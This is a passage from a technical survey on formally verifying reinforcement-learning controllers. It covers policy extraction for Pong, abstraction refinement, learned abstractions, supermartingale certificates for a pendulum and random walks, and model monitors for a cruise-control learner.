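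Zangooei and colleagues applied diffRL to Pensieve, Aurora and CMARS, a controller that allocates wireless resources. They found counterexamples that have practical consequences and could easily be missed by checks of individual situations. They also examined how the verdicts change during training, and compared networks of different sizes and several kinds of solver. Network size should matter more here than in whiRL's narrower queries, because fewer ReLU units are always active or always inactive over a wide range of inputs, which gives the solver more combinations to consider. The second copy of the network also doubles the number of units.

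They describe earlier tools, including whiRL, as limited to properties at fixed points. That description seems too strong, since the DeepRM proof covers every level of resource use. The clearer advance is the ability to compare two decisions without specifying which is right.

### Controllers with memory

Aurora's memory is ten past entries, all included in its input. A recurrent network instead carries hidden values from one step to the next, which can depend on everything it has observed. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) includes these hidden values in the state. Its method applies to systems of several agents and to all LTL formulas, provided that piecewise-linear constraints can describe or approximate the networks and the environment.

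They prove that the problem is decidable for formulas with a fixed time limit, because a finite set of constraints then describes all relevant runs. Without a limit, it is undecidable in general. A real number can store a counter of any size, and piecewise-linear steps can increase it, decrease it and test whether it is zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so a general method would also have to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

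Some individual cases can still be solved. Suppose a network has one hidden value h, which starts at 0 and changes at each step to relu(0.5 · h + o), where the observation o lies between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that h never exceeds 2. Propagating bounds through time gives upper limits of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 after the first three steps, and 1.998 after ten. This proves the property only up to a chosen number of steps. The invariant 0 ≤ h ≤ 2 proves it for every step, because if h is at most 2, the next value is at most 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2.

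Hosseini and colleagues provide three procedures. The first unrolls the system for a fixed number of steps, the second looks for runs that end in a loop, and the third uses invariants. Each is sound, meaning it never returns a wrong proof but may return no answer, or complete, meaning it finds a proof whenever the property holds. No procedure can be both sound and complete for every unbounded formula and also always finish.

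The method solves the resulting constraints with either bound propagation, which is fast but may return "unknown", or an exact technique based on mixed-integer linear programming. In tests on standard reinforcement learning environments, it was faster than the previous best method on every formula with a time limit, by up to a factor of ten. It also verified formulas without a time limit, which the authors describe as a first for such systems. Like whiRL, it treats the environment as an opponent that may pick any permitted next state. It therefore cannot check a requirement such as "at most 1% of runs contain a collision", which needs probabilities.

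## Pong: replacing the network by a policy that can be checked

The solvers used on ACAS Xu and Aurora had to account for every neuron, and whiRL needed another copy of the network for each step. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that trains a network as usual, trains a decision tree to imitate it, and verifies the tree instead of the network.

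A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as "is the ball's horizontal position below 12?", until it reaches a leaf, which specifies the action. The states that reach a given leaf form a box, so a few linear inequalities describe them. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves and therefore 16 boxes, while a network with 600 ReLU units can have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units.

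### Imitating the network where mistakes are expensive

VIPER builds on an older imitation method called DAgger and works in rounds:

1. It plays several games with the current tree (in the first round, with the network) and records the states.
2. It labels each recorded state with the action the network would take there.
3. It draws a weighted sample from all states recorded so far and trains a new tree on it.
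4. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best.

Using the tree to play Pong matters because its mistakes lead to states that the network rarely visits, and the tree has to learn what to do there.

DAgger trains a policy to take as few wrong actions as possible, but such a policy can still earn little reward. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a large prize behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the door, which it walks past, so it earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum.

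VIPER therefore weights each state by how much the worst action there would cost:

weight(s) = V(s) − the smallest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

V(s) is the network's expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is its expected return if it first takes action a. While the ball is far away, a wrong move might lower the expected return from 100 to 99, which gives a weight of 1. Just before the ball arrives, a wrong move might lower it from 100 to 20, which gives a weight of 80, so VIPER draws that state 80 times as often.

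With the weighted loss, VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger. On Atari Pong, with the screen reduced to seven numbers such as the ball's position and speed, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459. Bastani and colleagues also prove a better performance bound for the weighted loss than for DAgger's loss, but the proof requires the training problem to be convex. The training problem for decision trees is not convex, so the evidence for trees is experimental.

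### Proving that the paddle never misses

Nobody had a formal model of Atari Pong, so Bastani and colleagues wrote a simpler game. A ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high without losing speed, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The game ends when the paddle misses the ball. Five real numbers describe a state: the ball's two coordinates, its two velocity components and the paddle's position. A 600-neuron network and a 31-node decision tree both lasted the maximum of 250 steps in each of 50 test games.

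The property to prove is that the ball never gets past the paddle. This must hold for unlimited time, but it can be proved by checking only 40 steps at a time. Suppose the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed of at least 1 unit per step. It takes at most 40 steps to travel down 20 units and back up. If it always returns to the upper half within 40 steps, the same argument applies from there, so the ball never gets past the paddle.

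Between bounces, the ball moves in a straight line, and within each of the tree's boxes the paddle always moves the same way. The state space therefore splits into finitely many regions S₁, S₂, … in which the next state is a linear function of the current one. For step t, the constraint is

φₜ = for every i: if sₜ₋₁ is in Sᵢ, then sₜ = βᵢ · sₜ₋₁,

where βᵢ contains the coefficients for region Sᵢ. (The paper joins the regions with "or", which would permit any next state at all, so "and" must be meant.) The whole property is then

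(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀ ∧ s₀ is in the upper half) → some sₜ with 1 ≤ t ≤ 40 is in the upper half.

The solver Z3 searches for numbers that make this formula false. The formula has 205 unknowns, five for each of 41 states. Unrolling the original network in the same way would have required 40 copies of its 600 neurons.

Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and misses it. This failure had not appeared in any of the 50 test games.

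Bastani and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they used the counterexample to find a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and added a node at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. In the other, they left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either change, Z3 proved that the player never loses. Every check took less than five seconds.

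### The proof belongs to the tree

The original network did not have this failure, so the imitation must have introduced it. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether the network fails elsewhere. The two policies can choose different actions in the same state, so the proof for the repaired tree doesn't apply to the network, and anyone who wants to rely on the proof has to deploy the tree.

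This is acceptable if the tree plays as well as the network, but harder tasks need larger trees:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward, tree | Reward, network | Property checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for 10 steps |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Robustness at 5 states |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

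The cart-pole proof also replaces the physics with a linear approximation. For Atari Pong, the researchers could only compute how far a state can shift before the tree changes its action, which took under 3 seconds per state. When Reluplex checked a neural policy on five of the same states, it needed between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. No proof covers whole games in the two hardest tasks.

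### Equal boxes and an ordinary LTL checker

In *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022) divide the state space into boxes of equal size instead of learning where the boxes should be. To choose a box's action, they run the network on five random states inside it. If at least four give the same action, the whole box gets that action. Otherwise, they sample again. For continuous actions such as a force, they average the sampled actions.

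When a box straddles a boundary between two actions, the action assigned to it depends on chance. The table of actions used in the proof must therefore be the one deployed, since sampling again could produce a different policy.

To build a finite model, the method over-approximates each box's successors, much as Julian and Kochenderfer did with their cells. If a fact in the formula, such as "the position is above 0.5", holds in only part of a box, the model contains one copy of the box where the fact is true and one where it is false. The model checker Spot then takes the product of the model and an automaton for the negated formula, and searches it for a run that violates the property. Because the model can include transitions that the real system cannot make, a violation may be a false alarm.

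| System | Property | Boxes | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Eventually passes position 0.5 | 1.2 million | Proved | 45 minutes |
| Pendulum | Angle always within 90 degrees of upright | 728 | Proved | 5 seconds |
| Pendulum | After every negative angle, the angular velocity is positive at some point | 728 | Not proved | 6 seconds |
| Cart with a rotating arm (Tora) | All four state variables stay between −2 and 2 | 1 million | Proved for 24 steps | 46 minutes |
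| Four cars in a row | No two cars collide | 9,721 | Proved | 154 seconds |

Jin and colleagues did not prove the pendulum property, which they attribute to runs that exist only in the model. For Tora, they stopped at a million boxes. The network's size hardly affects the time. On the mountain car, a network with two layers of 16 neurons took 2,567 seconds, and one with two layers of 200 took 2,574.

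The starting conditions are narrow, however. The mountain-car proof covers only cars that start within a box 0.0001 units wide in both position and speed, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for their own mountain-car network covers every starting state. The number of equal-sized boxes also grows quickly with the number of variables. The four cars have seven variables and need few boxes only because the controller keeps them in a small part of the state space.

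### Splitting groups only where a proof fails

A coarse grouping gives false alarms, but a fine one has too many groups. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) starts with a coarse grouping and splits groups only where a false alarm shows that a distinction is missing. Researchers at Saarland University adapted CEGAR to neural policies without replacing the network.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) had introduced the underlying grouping. A predicate is a condition such as x ≤ 5, and states that satisfy exactly the same predicates form a group. One group leads to another if it contains a state where the network chooses an action that ends in the other group. A solver decides whether such a state exists, and each query needs only one copy of the network, however long the run. COOL-MC's lumping similarly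 permits every action that the network chooses in at least one state of a group.

The researchers had to choose the predicates by hand. Too few predicates made each group large and the queries slow, while too many made the number of groups explode. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated the choice with CEGAR.

For example, a robot on a track with positions 0 to 9 starts at 0 and must never reach 9. It can step forward by one, stay, or leap to 9. The network makes it step forward at positions 0 to 5, stay at 6 and 8, and leap at 7. The robot therefore stops at 6 and is safe, but the algorithm still has to verify this.

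1. With no predicates, all positions form one group, which contains both the start and position 9. No single position is both, so the algorithm splits off 9.
2. The groups are now 0–8 and 9. The solver finds that the network leaps on 7, so the first group leads to the second. The algorithm replays this from the start. A leap from 0 would indeed reach 9, but the network steps on 0, so this is a false alarm. The algorithm separates 0 from 7 with the predicate x < 7.
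3. The groups are now 0–6, 7–8 and 9. The network never leaves the first group, so the policy is safe.

Ordinary CEGAR deals with false alarms in which the movement is impossible. Step 2 deals with a new kind, in which the movement is possible but the network would not choose it. The exact boundary between the network's choices can have a complicated shape, so Vinzent and colleagues approximate it with simple thresholds like x < 7. They prove that the algorithm still always finds an answer, which is plausible because all variables are whole numbers within fixed limits and the groups can shrink to single states.

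They compared the tool with an encoding of the same policies for nuXmv, an established model checker. nuXmv was sometimes better at finding unsafe runs, but only the new tool proved any policy safe. A heuristic search for unsafe runs often made the new tool faster by orders of magnitude. Its proofs apply to the trained network itself, an advantage over VIPER, but it requires a formal model with integer variables. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that most of the speed-ups in the 2022 version work only for ReLU networks.

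Neither version could handle probabilities. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to probabilistic models.

CEGAR can also guide training. In *Trainify* (2022), Jin, Tian and colleagues argue that checking only after training finds faults late and leaves the checker with an infinite state space and an opaque network. They instead train the policy on groups of states from the beginning. The network receives a group as its input, so all states in the group get the same action, and there is no need to extract a second policy by sampling. When the checker finds a counterexample, they refine the groups and continue training. Like the tree, the grouping is part of the policy, so it has to stay in place when the controller is in use.

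### Learning the model as well

All these methods require a model of the environment. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn one from runs of the trained policy. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to produce three things:

- an encoder e, which assigns every real state to one of finitely many "latent" states,
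- a latent MDP, with learned probabilities for moving between those states,
- a distilled policy, which imitates the original but chooses actions from the latent state.

PRISM or Storm can check the latent MDP under the distilled policy. In operation, the encoder maps each real state to a latent state, and the distilled policy picks the action. The verification result therefore doesn't cover the original network, and it is useful only if the latent MDP predicts the real environment well.

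Let Q(s, a) be the discounted probability of reaching a chosen set of states, such as "collision", when the controller takes a in s and then follows the distilled policy. Let Q̄ be the same quantity in the latent MDP. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

average of |Q(s, a) − Q̄(e(s), a)| ≤ γ · L / (1 − γ).

L is the average difference between the real and the predicted distribution of the next latent state, measured as the largest difference in probability over all sets of latent states. The average is over the states and actions that occur in the long run under the distilled policy, and γ is the discount factor. For expected rewards, the bound has a further term for errors in the predicted reward.

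Measuring L directly would require many samples of the next state from the same starting point, which a running system cannot provide. The researchers replace it with a larger quantity that one run of T steps is enough to estimate:

L̂ = average over the run of 1 − (latent probability of the transition that actually occurred).

The estimate is within ε of the true value of this larger quantity with probability at least 1 − δ if T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 21,900 steps. But the bound multiplies every error by γ / (1 − γ):

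| γ | Multiplier | Largest L̂ for a bound of 0.05 | Steps to keep the sampling error in the bound below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.0056 | 1.8 million |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.0005 | 215 million |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.00005 | 22 billion |

A low γ avoids these numbers but gives almost no weight to late accidents. At γ = 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen after 50 steps counts as a probability of 0.005.

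Randomness in the environment also loosens the measured bound. Suppose the latent MDP reproduces the robot's short route exactly, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then L is 0, but the larger quantity is 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.34. If every step were this random, the bound at γ = 0.9 would be about 3, which is too large to constrain a probability. The measured bound is therefore informative only when most latent transitions are nearly certain.

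The theorem also assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that under any policy a run settles into a single long-run pattern. Delgrange and colleagues argue that this holds for every task with repeated episodes. Rewards must lie within known limits. The encoder must never map a collision state and a safe state to the same latent state, which they ensure by writing the labels into the latent state. The formula for T comes from Hoeffding's inequality, so it treats the steps as independent draws from the long-run behaviour, although successive steps of a run usually depend on each other.

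Even then, the bound applies to an average. For two particular states that share a latent state, the bound on their difference grows in proportion to 1/ξ(s), where ξ(s) is how often the controller visits s. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rarely visited states, such as those just before a rare accident.

Training was also delicate. On cart-pole, the encoder at first assigned all states to only two latent states, and the researchers had to change how they sampled the training data. Their next version, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), measures error differently during training and no longer needs such fixes. It distilled policies up to ten times faster and generally produced better abstractions. Some distilled policies outperformed the originals.

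*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, February 2026) proposes agents that keep learning and checking such models while they operate. Language models would write candidate models in PRISM's language and receive errors back from a checker. The paper contains no experiments, and it acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume fixed data. As an example of the danger, it describes a delivery robot, trained in a warehouse's main corridor, that finds a shortcut. The robot's model rates the shortcut as safe only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it.

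Delgrange also cites two recent results from the same line of work. One, presented in 2025, composes separately learned policies with formal guarantees. The other, *Deep SPI* (2026), gives conditions under which an update to a deep policy is guaranteed not to make it worse, based on a learned model. Delgrange says the theory does not yet have a practical algorithm that uses the model to choose actions.

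## The inverted pendulum: proofs for continuous states

An inverted pendulum is a rod balanced on a pivot that a motor has to keep upright. Its state consists of two real numbers, the angle and the angular velocity, and a random disturbance shifts the state a little at every step. Because the states are real-valued, a model checker like Storm has no finite list of states to check. Jin and colleagues divided a pendulum's states into boxes, but their result contains no probabilities. One could also turn the boxes into an MDP with approximate transition probabilities. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) points out, however, that the approximation error accumulates with every step, so these methods only cover runs of a fixed length.

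The proof uses a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state. If V meets four conditions, the controller has at least a given probability of reaching its target safely, with no time limit.

### Four conditions and a bound

Let p be the probability to be proved. The conditions are:

1. V is at least 0 in every state.
2. V is at most 1 in every possible starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
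4. In every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than the current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) includes a random walk simple enough to check by hand. The walk starts at a number x between 2 and 3. Each step adds a random number, uniformly distributed between −2 and 1, so the walk decreases by 0.5 per step on average. If it passes 100, it gets stuck there. The task is to reach 0 or less before passing 100.

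The function V(x) = (x + 2)/5 is a certificate for p = 0.95. The walk cannot fall below −2 up to and including the step that reaches the target, so V is never negative. At the start, V is at most (3 + 2)/5 = 1. Beyond 100, V is more than 20.4, which exceeds 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Each step lowers V by 0.5/5 = 0.1 on average.

To see why this proves the bound, follow V along a run and stop when the walk reaches the target or V reaches 20. If the run stops at the target, count V as 0 from then on, and if it stops because V got too high, count it as 20. The expected value of this quantity never rises, which makes it a supermartingale, and it starts at 1 or less. Let q be the probability that V has reached 20 within n steps. These runs alone contribute 20 · q to the expected value, and no run contributes a negative amount, so

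20 · q ≤ 1, and q ≤ 0.05.

This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%. The walk also cannot continue forever. It falls by at least ε = 0.1 per step on average, and its average total fall is at most 1, so it stops after at most 1/0.1 = 10 steps on average. At least 95% of runs therefore reach the target safely.

### Training the policy and the certificate together

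For the pendulum, nobody knows a suitable V in advance, so Žikelić and colleagues train a neural network to represent it. Their model limits the angle (in radians) and the angular velocity to values between −0.7 and 0.7. The pendulum starts with both between −0.3 and 0.3, and the target is the set of states with both between −0.2 and 0.2. A state is unsafe if the pendulum leans at least 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees, to one side and is not moving back.

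The policy and V are separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. The last layer of V can only output positive numbers, which takes care of the first condition. The procedure is a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. PPO trains an initial policy with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states.
2. The learner trains V with a loss that is positive wherever a sampled state violates one of the conditions. From the second round on, it adjusts the policy with the same loss.
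3. The verifier places a grid over the state space and checks the conditions.
4. If a check fails, the offending points go into the training data, the grid becomes finer, and the loop returns to step 2.
5. If all checks pass, the policy has a proof. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

For the starting and unsafe states, the verifier propagates bounds through V for each grid cell, as some of the ACAS Xu verifiers do. The fourth condition is harder to check because it involves an average over all disturbances. The verifier divides the disturbances into small intervals, computes an upper bound on V for each, and averages these bounds, weighted by probability. It does this only at grid points, so it also has to account for the states in between.

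It uses Lipschitz constants for this purpose. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L · d. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the constants of the certificate, the policy and the system's dynamics, and suppose every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. Moving from the grid point to such a state has two effects:

- V itself changes by at most L_V · τ.
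- The action changes by at most L_π · τ, so the next state moves by at most L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ, and the value of V there changes by at most L_V · L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ.

The total is at most K · τ, where

K = L_V · (L_f · (1 + L_π) + 1).

If V falls by more than K · τ on average at every relevant grid point, it also falls everywhere in between. In the random walk, L_V is 0.2, L_f is 1 and there is no policy, so K is 0.4. Since V falls by 0.1 per step, any τ below 0.25 is enough, and about 200 points cover the range up to 100.

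### What they proved

The table lists the highest probability that Žikelić and colleagues proved for each task. For comparison, they tried an older kind of certificate that is trained without accounting for unsafe states, and then derived a probability from it.

| Task | Certificate trained without unsafe states | Certificate with all four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited control | 83.4% | 93.3% |
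| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Steering between two obstacles | Failed | 90.4% |

They report a three-hour time limit but no times for individual tasks. The percentages are lower bounds, so the controllers may be considerably safer.

In a second experiment, they started from policies with only 20 rounds of PPO training. When they froze the policy and trained only V, they found no proof for any task. When they trained both, they proved 96.7% for the linear system after four rounds of the loop and 80.9% for the obstacle task after three, but still found no proof for the pendulum. They conclude that a policy trained with a tailored reward needs correction before it can have a guarantee. That may be true of these policies, but the failed attempts do not prove it, because a frozen policy may be safe enough and still have a Lipschitz constant too large for the grid.

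The 96.7% is also higher than the 93.3% in the table, although the policy started with less training. The result evidently depends on both the quality of the controller and how well the search for V happens to go.

The guarantee covers the pendulum only until it reaches the target. A run succeeds if the pendulum gets close to upright without first entering an unsafe state, even if it falls over later, so a run that starts inside the target succeeds immediately. To cover what happens after the pendulum reaches the target, one can drop the target and require only that V does not rise on average. The same argument then bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

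Such a function is called a stochastic barrier function. Engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system without randomness settles down. A Lyapunov function must fall at every step, not just on average, so a run can never return to a higher value of V. Manganaris and colleagues list both types, along with contraction metrics, among the certificates that researchers now train as neural networks. Earlier methods mostly computed polynomial certificates by convex optimisation, which requires polynomial dynamics and scales poorly with the number of variables.

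### Why the cost grows with dimension

All three tasks have only two state variables, and the pendulum's numbers show why tasks with more are difficult. A proof of 92.1% requires V to be at least 12.7 in the unsafe states. V rises from at most 1 at an angle of 0.3 to at least 12.7 at 0.6, so L_V is at least 11.7/0.3 = 39. L_f is at least 1 because a change in the current angle carries over to the next one, so K is at least 78. At a starting state outside the target, V is at most 1 and must fall by more than K · τ without becoming negative, so τ must be below 1/78, or about 0.013.

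The next table shows how many grid points this requires if each variable ranges from −0.7 to 0.7. The method measures distance by adding up the differences in all variables, so with more variables the points also have to be closer together.

| State variables | Proved probability | Grid points, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.1% | 12,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 850,000 |
| 4 | 92.1% | 2 billion |
| 6 | 92.1% | 10¹⁵ |

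These figures are optimistic because they hold only for a policy that always chooses the same action (L_π = 0). A policy that reacts to the state needs a finer grid, so the learner's loss penalizes large Lipschitz constants. Using one K for the whole state space is also wasteful, because the steepest part of V determines how fine the grid must be everywhere.

The method also needs the equations of motion, a Lipschitz constant for them and the exact distribution of the disturbances. Delgrange lists poor scaling and the need for known, differentiable dynamics among the main obstacles to using neural certificates and shields in open-ended environments.

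### Certificates for temporal logic

The property proved for the pendulum is ¬unsafe U target. A formula like the patrol robot's needs a certificate on the product of the system and an automaton. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced the first such certificate for all ω-regular properties, but the certificate works only for properties that hold with probability 1.

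Henzinger and colleagues extended the idea to other probabilities. They run the system alongside a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and use two functions:

- The *safety certificate* starts at or below some negative number η and is at least 0 in every state where the automaton can no longer accept. While it is at or below 0, it falls by at least ε per step on average, and its changes in a single step stay within a range of length M.
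- The *liveness certificate* is never negative. It falls on average outside the accepting states and may rise by a limited amount in them.

The safety certificate shows that the run stays in a good region with probability at least p. The liveness certificate shows that a run which stays there is certain to return to the accepting states infinitely often, since a nonnegative quantity cannot fall forever. Together, they prove that the formula holds with probability at least p.

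For the random walk, the formula is G F (x ≤ 0), and Henzinger and colleagues give the safety certificate −9 + 5x/16. It has η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1. The probability that it ever reaches 0 is at most

exp(8 · η · ε / M²) = exp(−10) = 0.000045.

The formula therefore holds with a probability of more than 0.9999. The certificate (x + 2)/5 gave only 0.95 for a simpler property of the same walk. The new bound is higher because M limits the size of each step, so rising that far takes many unlucky steps, and their combined probability shrinks exponentially.

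Finding these functions requires no training. The user fixes their form, for example straight lines with unknown coefficients, and a solver such as Z3 looks for coefficients that meet all the conditions. On six formulas about the walk, this took between 0.35 and 172 seconds. For five formulas about a version with a controller, the solver also found the controller, in at most 47 seconds. All these examples have a single variable. The algorithm also requires the dynamics and the controller to be piecewise polynomial or polynomial, so it does not apply to the pendulum's neural network. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) presents a similar polynomial approach that can compute upper as well as lower bounds on the probability.

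A property can hold even when no certificate for it exists. For example, a random walk that steps left or right with equal probability is certain to reach 0 eventually, but the average time it takes is infinite. A function that fell by ε at every step would make that average finite, so no such function exists.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already trains networks to estimate a policy's value function Vᵖ, the expected return from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, this function contains a certificate.

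The simplest case is a formula that requires the run to visit a set T again and again. Let the reward be 1 in T and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor γ below 1. No state can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − Vᵖ(s)

is never negative. Outside T, the immediate reward is 0, and the value of a state is γ times the expected value of the next state. The next state is therefore worth Vᵖ(s)/γ on average, which is more than Vᵖ(s). As the value rises, W falls by

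(1/γ − 1) · Vᵖ(s).

This amount needs a positive lower bound that holds for all states. The theorem therefore assumes that the policy is certain to return to T and that the expected return time never exceeds some constant.

Abate and colleagues illustrate their results with a number x that starts at 100. Each step halves x and adds a random disturbance of at most 0.1. After seven steps, x lies between −1 and 1 and stays there. If T is this interval and γ is 0.99, W is 6.8 at the start, 5.9 after one step and 0 from the seventh step on.

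For general LTL formulas, the automaton's condition consists of pairs (A, B), each requiring that a run which visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. The paper proposes two reward functions for such a pair. The first gives a reward of 1 in B and in every state from which the policy will never visit A or B again. This requires knowing the policy's long-run behaviour, which is usually unrealistic. The second gives a positive reward in B and a smaller penalty in the rest of A, so it can be determined directly from the formula. But it discounts only the steps on which a reward or penalty occurs, and nobody has yet established how well such values can be learned from data in practice.

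The theorem covers the value function of a fixed policy under one of these rewards. A value network from training with a different reward does not qualify, so an engineer would have to evaluate the finished policy again. The policy must also satisfy the formula with probability 1, which is stricter than the pendulum's 92.1%.

The experiments confirm the theorem on a slippery 20 × 20 maze. For each of eight formulas, Abate and colleagues took one policy that satisfies it with certainty and one that does not, and computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. The certificate conditions held for all eight satisfying policies and failed for all the others, including one that satisfies its formula with probability 0.83. PRISM gave matching results. PRISM alone is enough for a maze of this size, so the experiments do not yet show a practical advantage.

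### What approximation error does

In a continuous state space, a network can only approximate the value function. If its values are off by at most e, W may be too low by e in the current state and too high by e in the next, which would make the measured fall 2e smaller than the true one. The proof still holds if e is less than half the smallest true fall.

How small this is depends on how long the policy takes to return. For a robot that visits T at regular intervals and earns 1 each time, the formula for W gives:

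| Steps between visits | γ | Smallest fall of W per step | Largest safe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0059 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000002 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.00058 | 0.00029 |

With 100 steps between visits, the values lie between about 0.6 and 1.6, so the network would have to be accurate to roughly 0.3% in every reachable state. Ordinary training keeps the average error low but doesn't limit the error in individual states.

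An inaccurate network cannot produce a false proof, however. Abate and colleagues stress that any W that passes a direct check of the conditions is a valid certificate, no matter where it came from. If approximation error makes the check fail, the engineer cannot tell whether the policy or the network is at fault. How to find and correct such errors is an open question, and as of May 2026 Abate and colleagues knew of no method that learns certificates for all ω-regular properties from data.

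The direct check requires a set of states that the policy never leaves, which is easy to compute in a maze but difficult in a continuous space. For a neural W, someone would also have to verify the expected fall between sampled points. A Lipschitz grid like the pendulum's could do this, but the margin K · τ would have to be smaller than the falls in the table, which are small.

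## Cruise control and aircraft taxiing: when the model does not match the world

The robot's long route passed its check with a success probability of 0.972. Suppose that the real robot, when in m, falls into the hole with probability 0.05 instead of 0.02 and reaches the goal with probability 0.67 instead of 0.7. The route then succeeds with probability 0.67 / 0.72 = 0.931, which is below the required 0.95. Only observations of the real robot can reveal such an error, and this takes many visits to m. In 100 visits, the robot would fall five times on average instead of two, but even if the model were correct, it would fall five or more times in about 5% of such samples.

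When the model describes physical motion without chance, a single step can be enough to expose a mismatch.

### Cruise control with a monitor

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) applies this to a simulated car that learns to follow another car without hitting it. The state consists of the gap between the cars and their relative speed v, which is negative while the gap is shrinking. At least once every T seconds, the learner chooses a relative acceleration: A to widen the gap, −B to close it, or 0 if v is zero.

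The list of safe actions comes from KeYmaera X, which is a theorem prover and not a model checker. It does not go through states. It checks a logical proof, parts of which a person may have to supply, and the proof covers all real-valued gaps and speeds, all positive values of A, B and T, and unlimited time. The argument needs an invariant, which here can be

gap ≥ v² / (2A).

The right-hand side is the distance the car needs to stop approaching. Widening the gap always preserves this condition. Closing it is safe only if

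gap + v · T − B · T² / 2 − (v − B · T)² / (2A) ≥ 0.

The first three terms give the gap after T seconds, and the last is the distance the car would then need to brake to an approach speed of zero. With A = B = 2 m/s², T = 1 second and an approach speed of 6 m/s, the invariant requires a gap of at least 9 metres, and the learner may increase its approach speed only if the gap is at least 23 metres.

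The ModelPlex method derives two tests from the verified model. The controller monitor tests whether an action is on the safe list for the current state. The model monitor tests whether the model permits the step that just happened. If the gap was 30 metres, the approach speed was 6 m/s and the car chose to widen the gap, then a second later the gap should be 30 − 6 + 1 = 25 metres and the approach speed 4 m/s. If the sensors report 23 metres, the step fails the test. Mitsch notes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Reinforcement Learning* that such tests need little computation during operation, because they only do arithmetic on measured values and the computationally demanding reasoning is done beforehand.

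The learner then acts as follows:

1. The model monitor tests the last step.
2. If the step fits the model, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor allows.
3. If it does not fit, the learner may choose any action, including those the proof had excluded.

Fulton and Platzer justify step 3 on the grounds that the list of safe actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong. The logic is correct, but it doesn't make a free choice a good one. If a gust pushes the car two metres closer to the one in front, widening the gap is still the obvious response.

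They prove that every state the car reaches is safe, even during training, provided that the real environment always responds to an allowed action in a way the model permits. The result extends to the finished policy if the designer also supplies a fallback policy known to be safe. Once a step violates the model, the theorem guarantees nothing. The monitor also detects a violation only after it has happened, which can be too late. A car approaching at 6 m/s needs 9 metres to brake, so a gap of 10 metres satisfies the invariant. If a disturbance cuts the gap to 8 metres, the car will crash. Its later steps may all fit the model and pass the monitor's test, but the proof no longer applies because the car has left the invariant.

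### A safe car that falls behind

Fulton and Platzer trained the car with Q-learning, with and without the monitors. They then ran each policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which no policy could avoid a crash. In a second version of the environment, the simulator had a 5% chance of moving the cars two units closer together, a jump the model does not allow for. The table shows the outcomes after 100,000 training steps.

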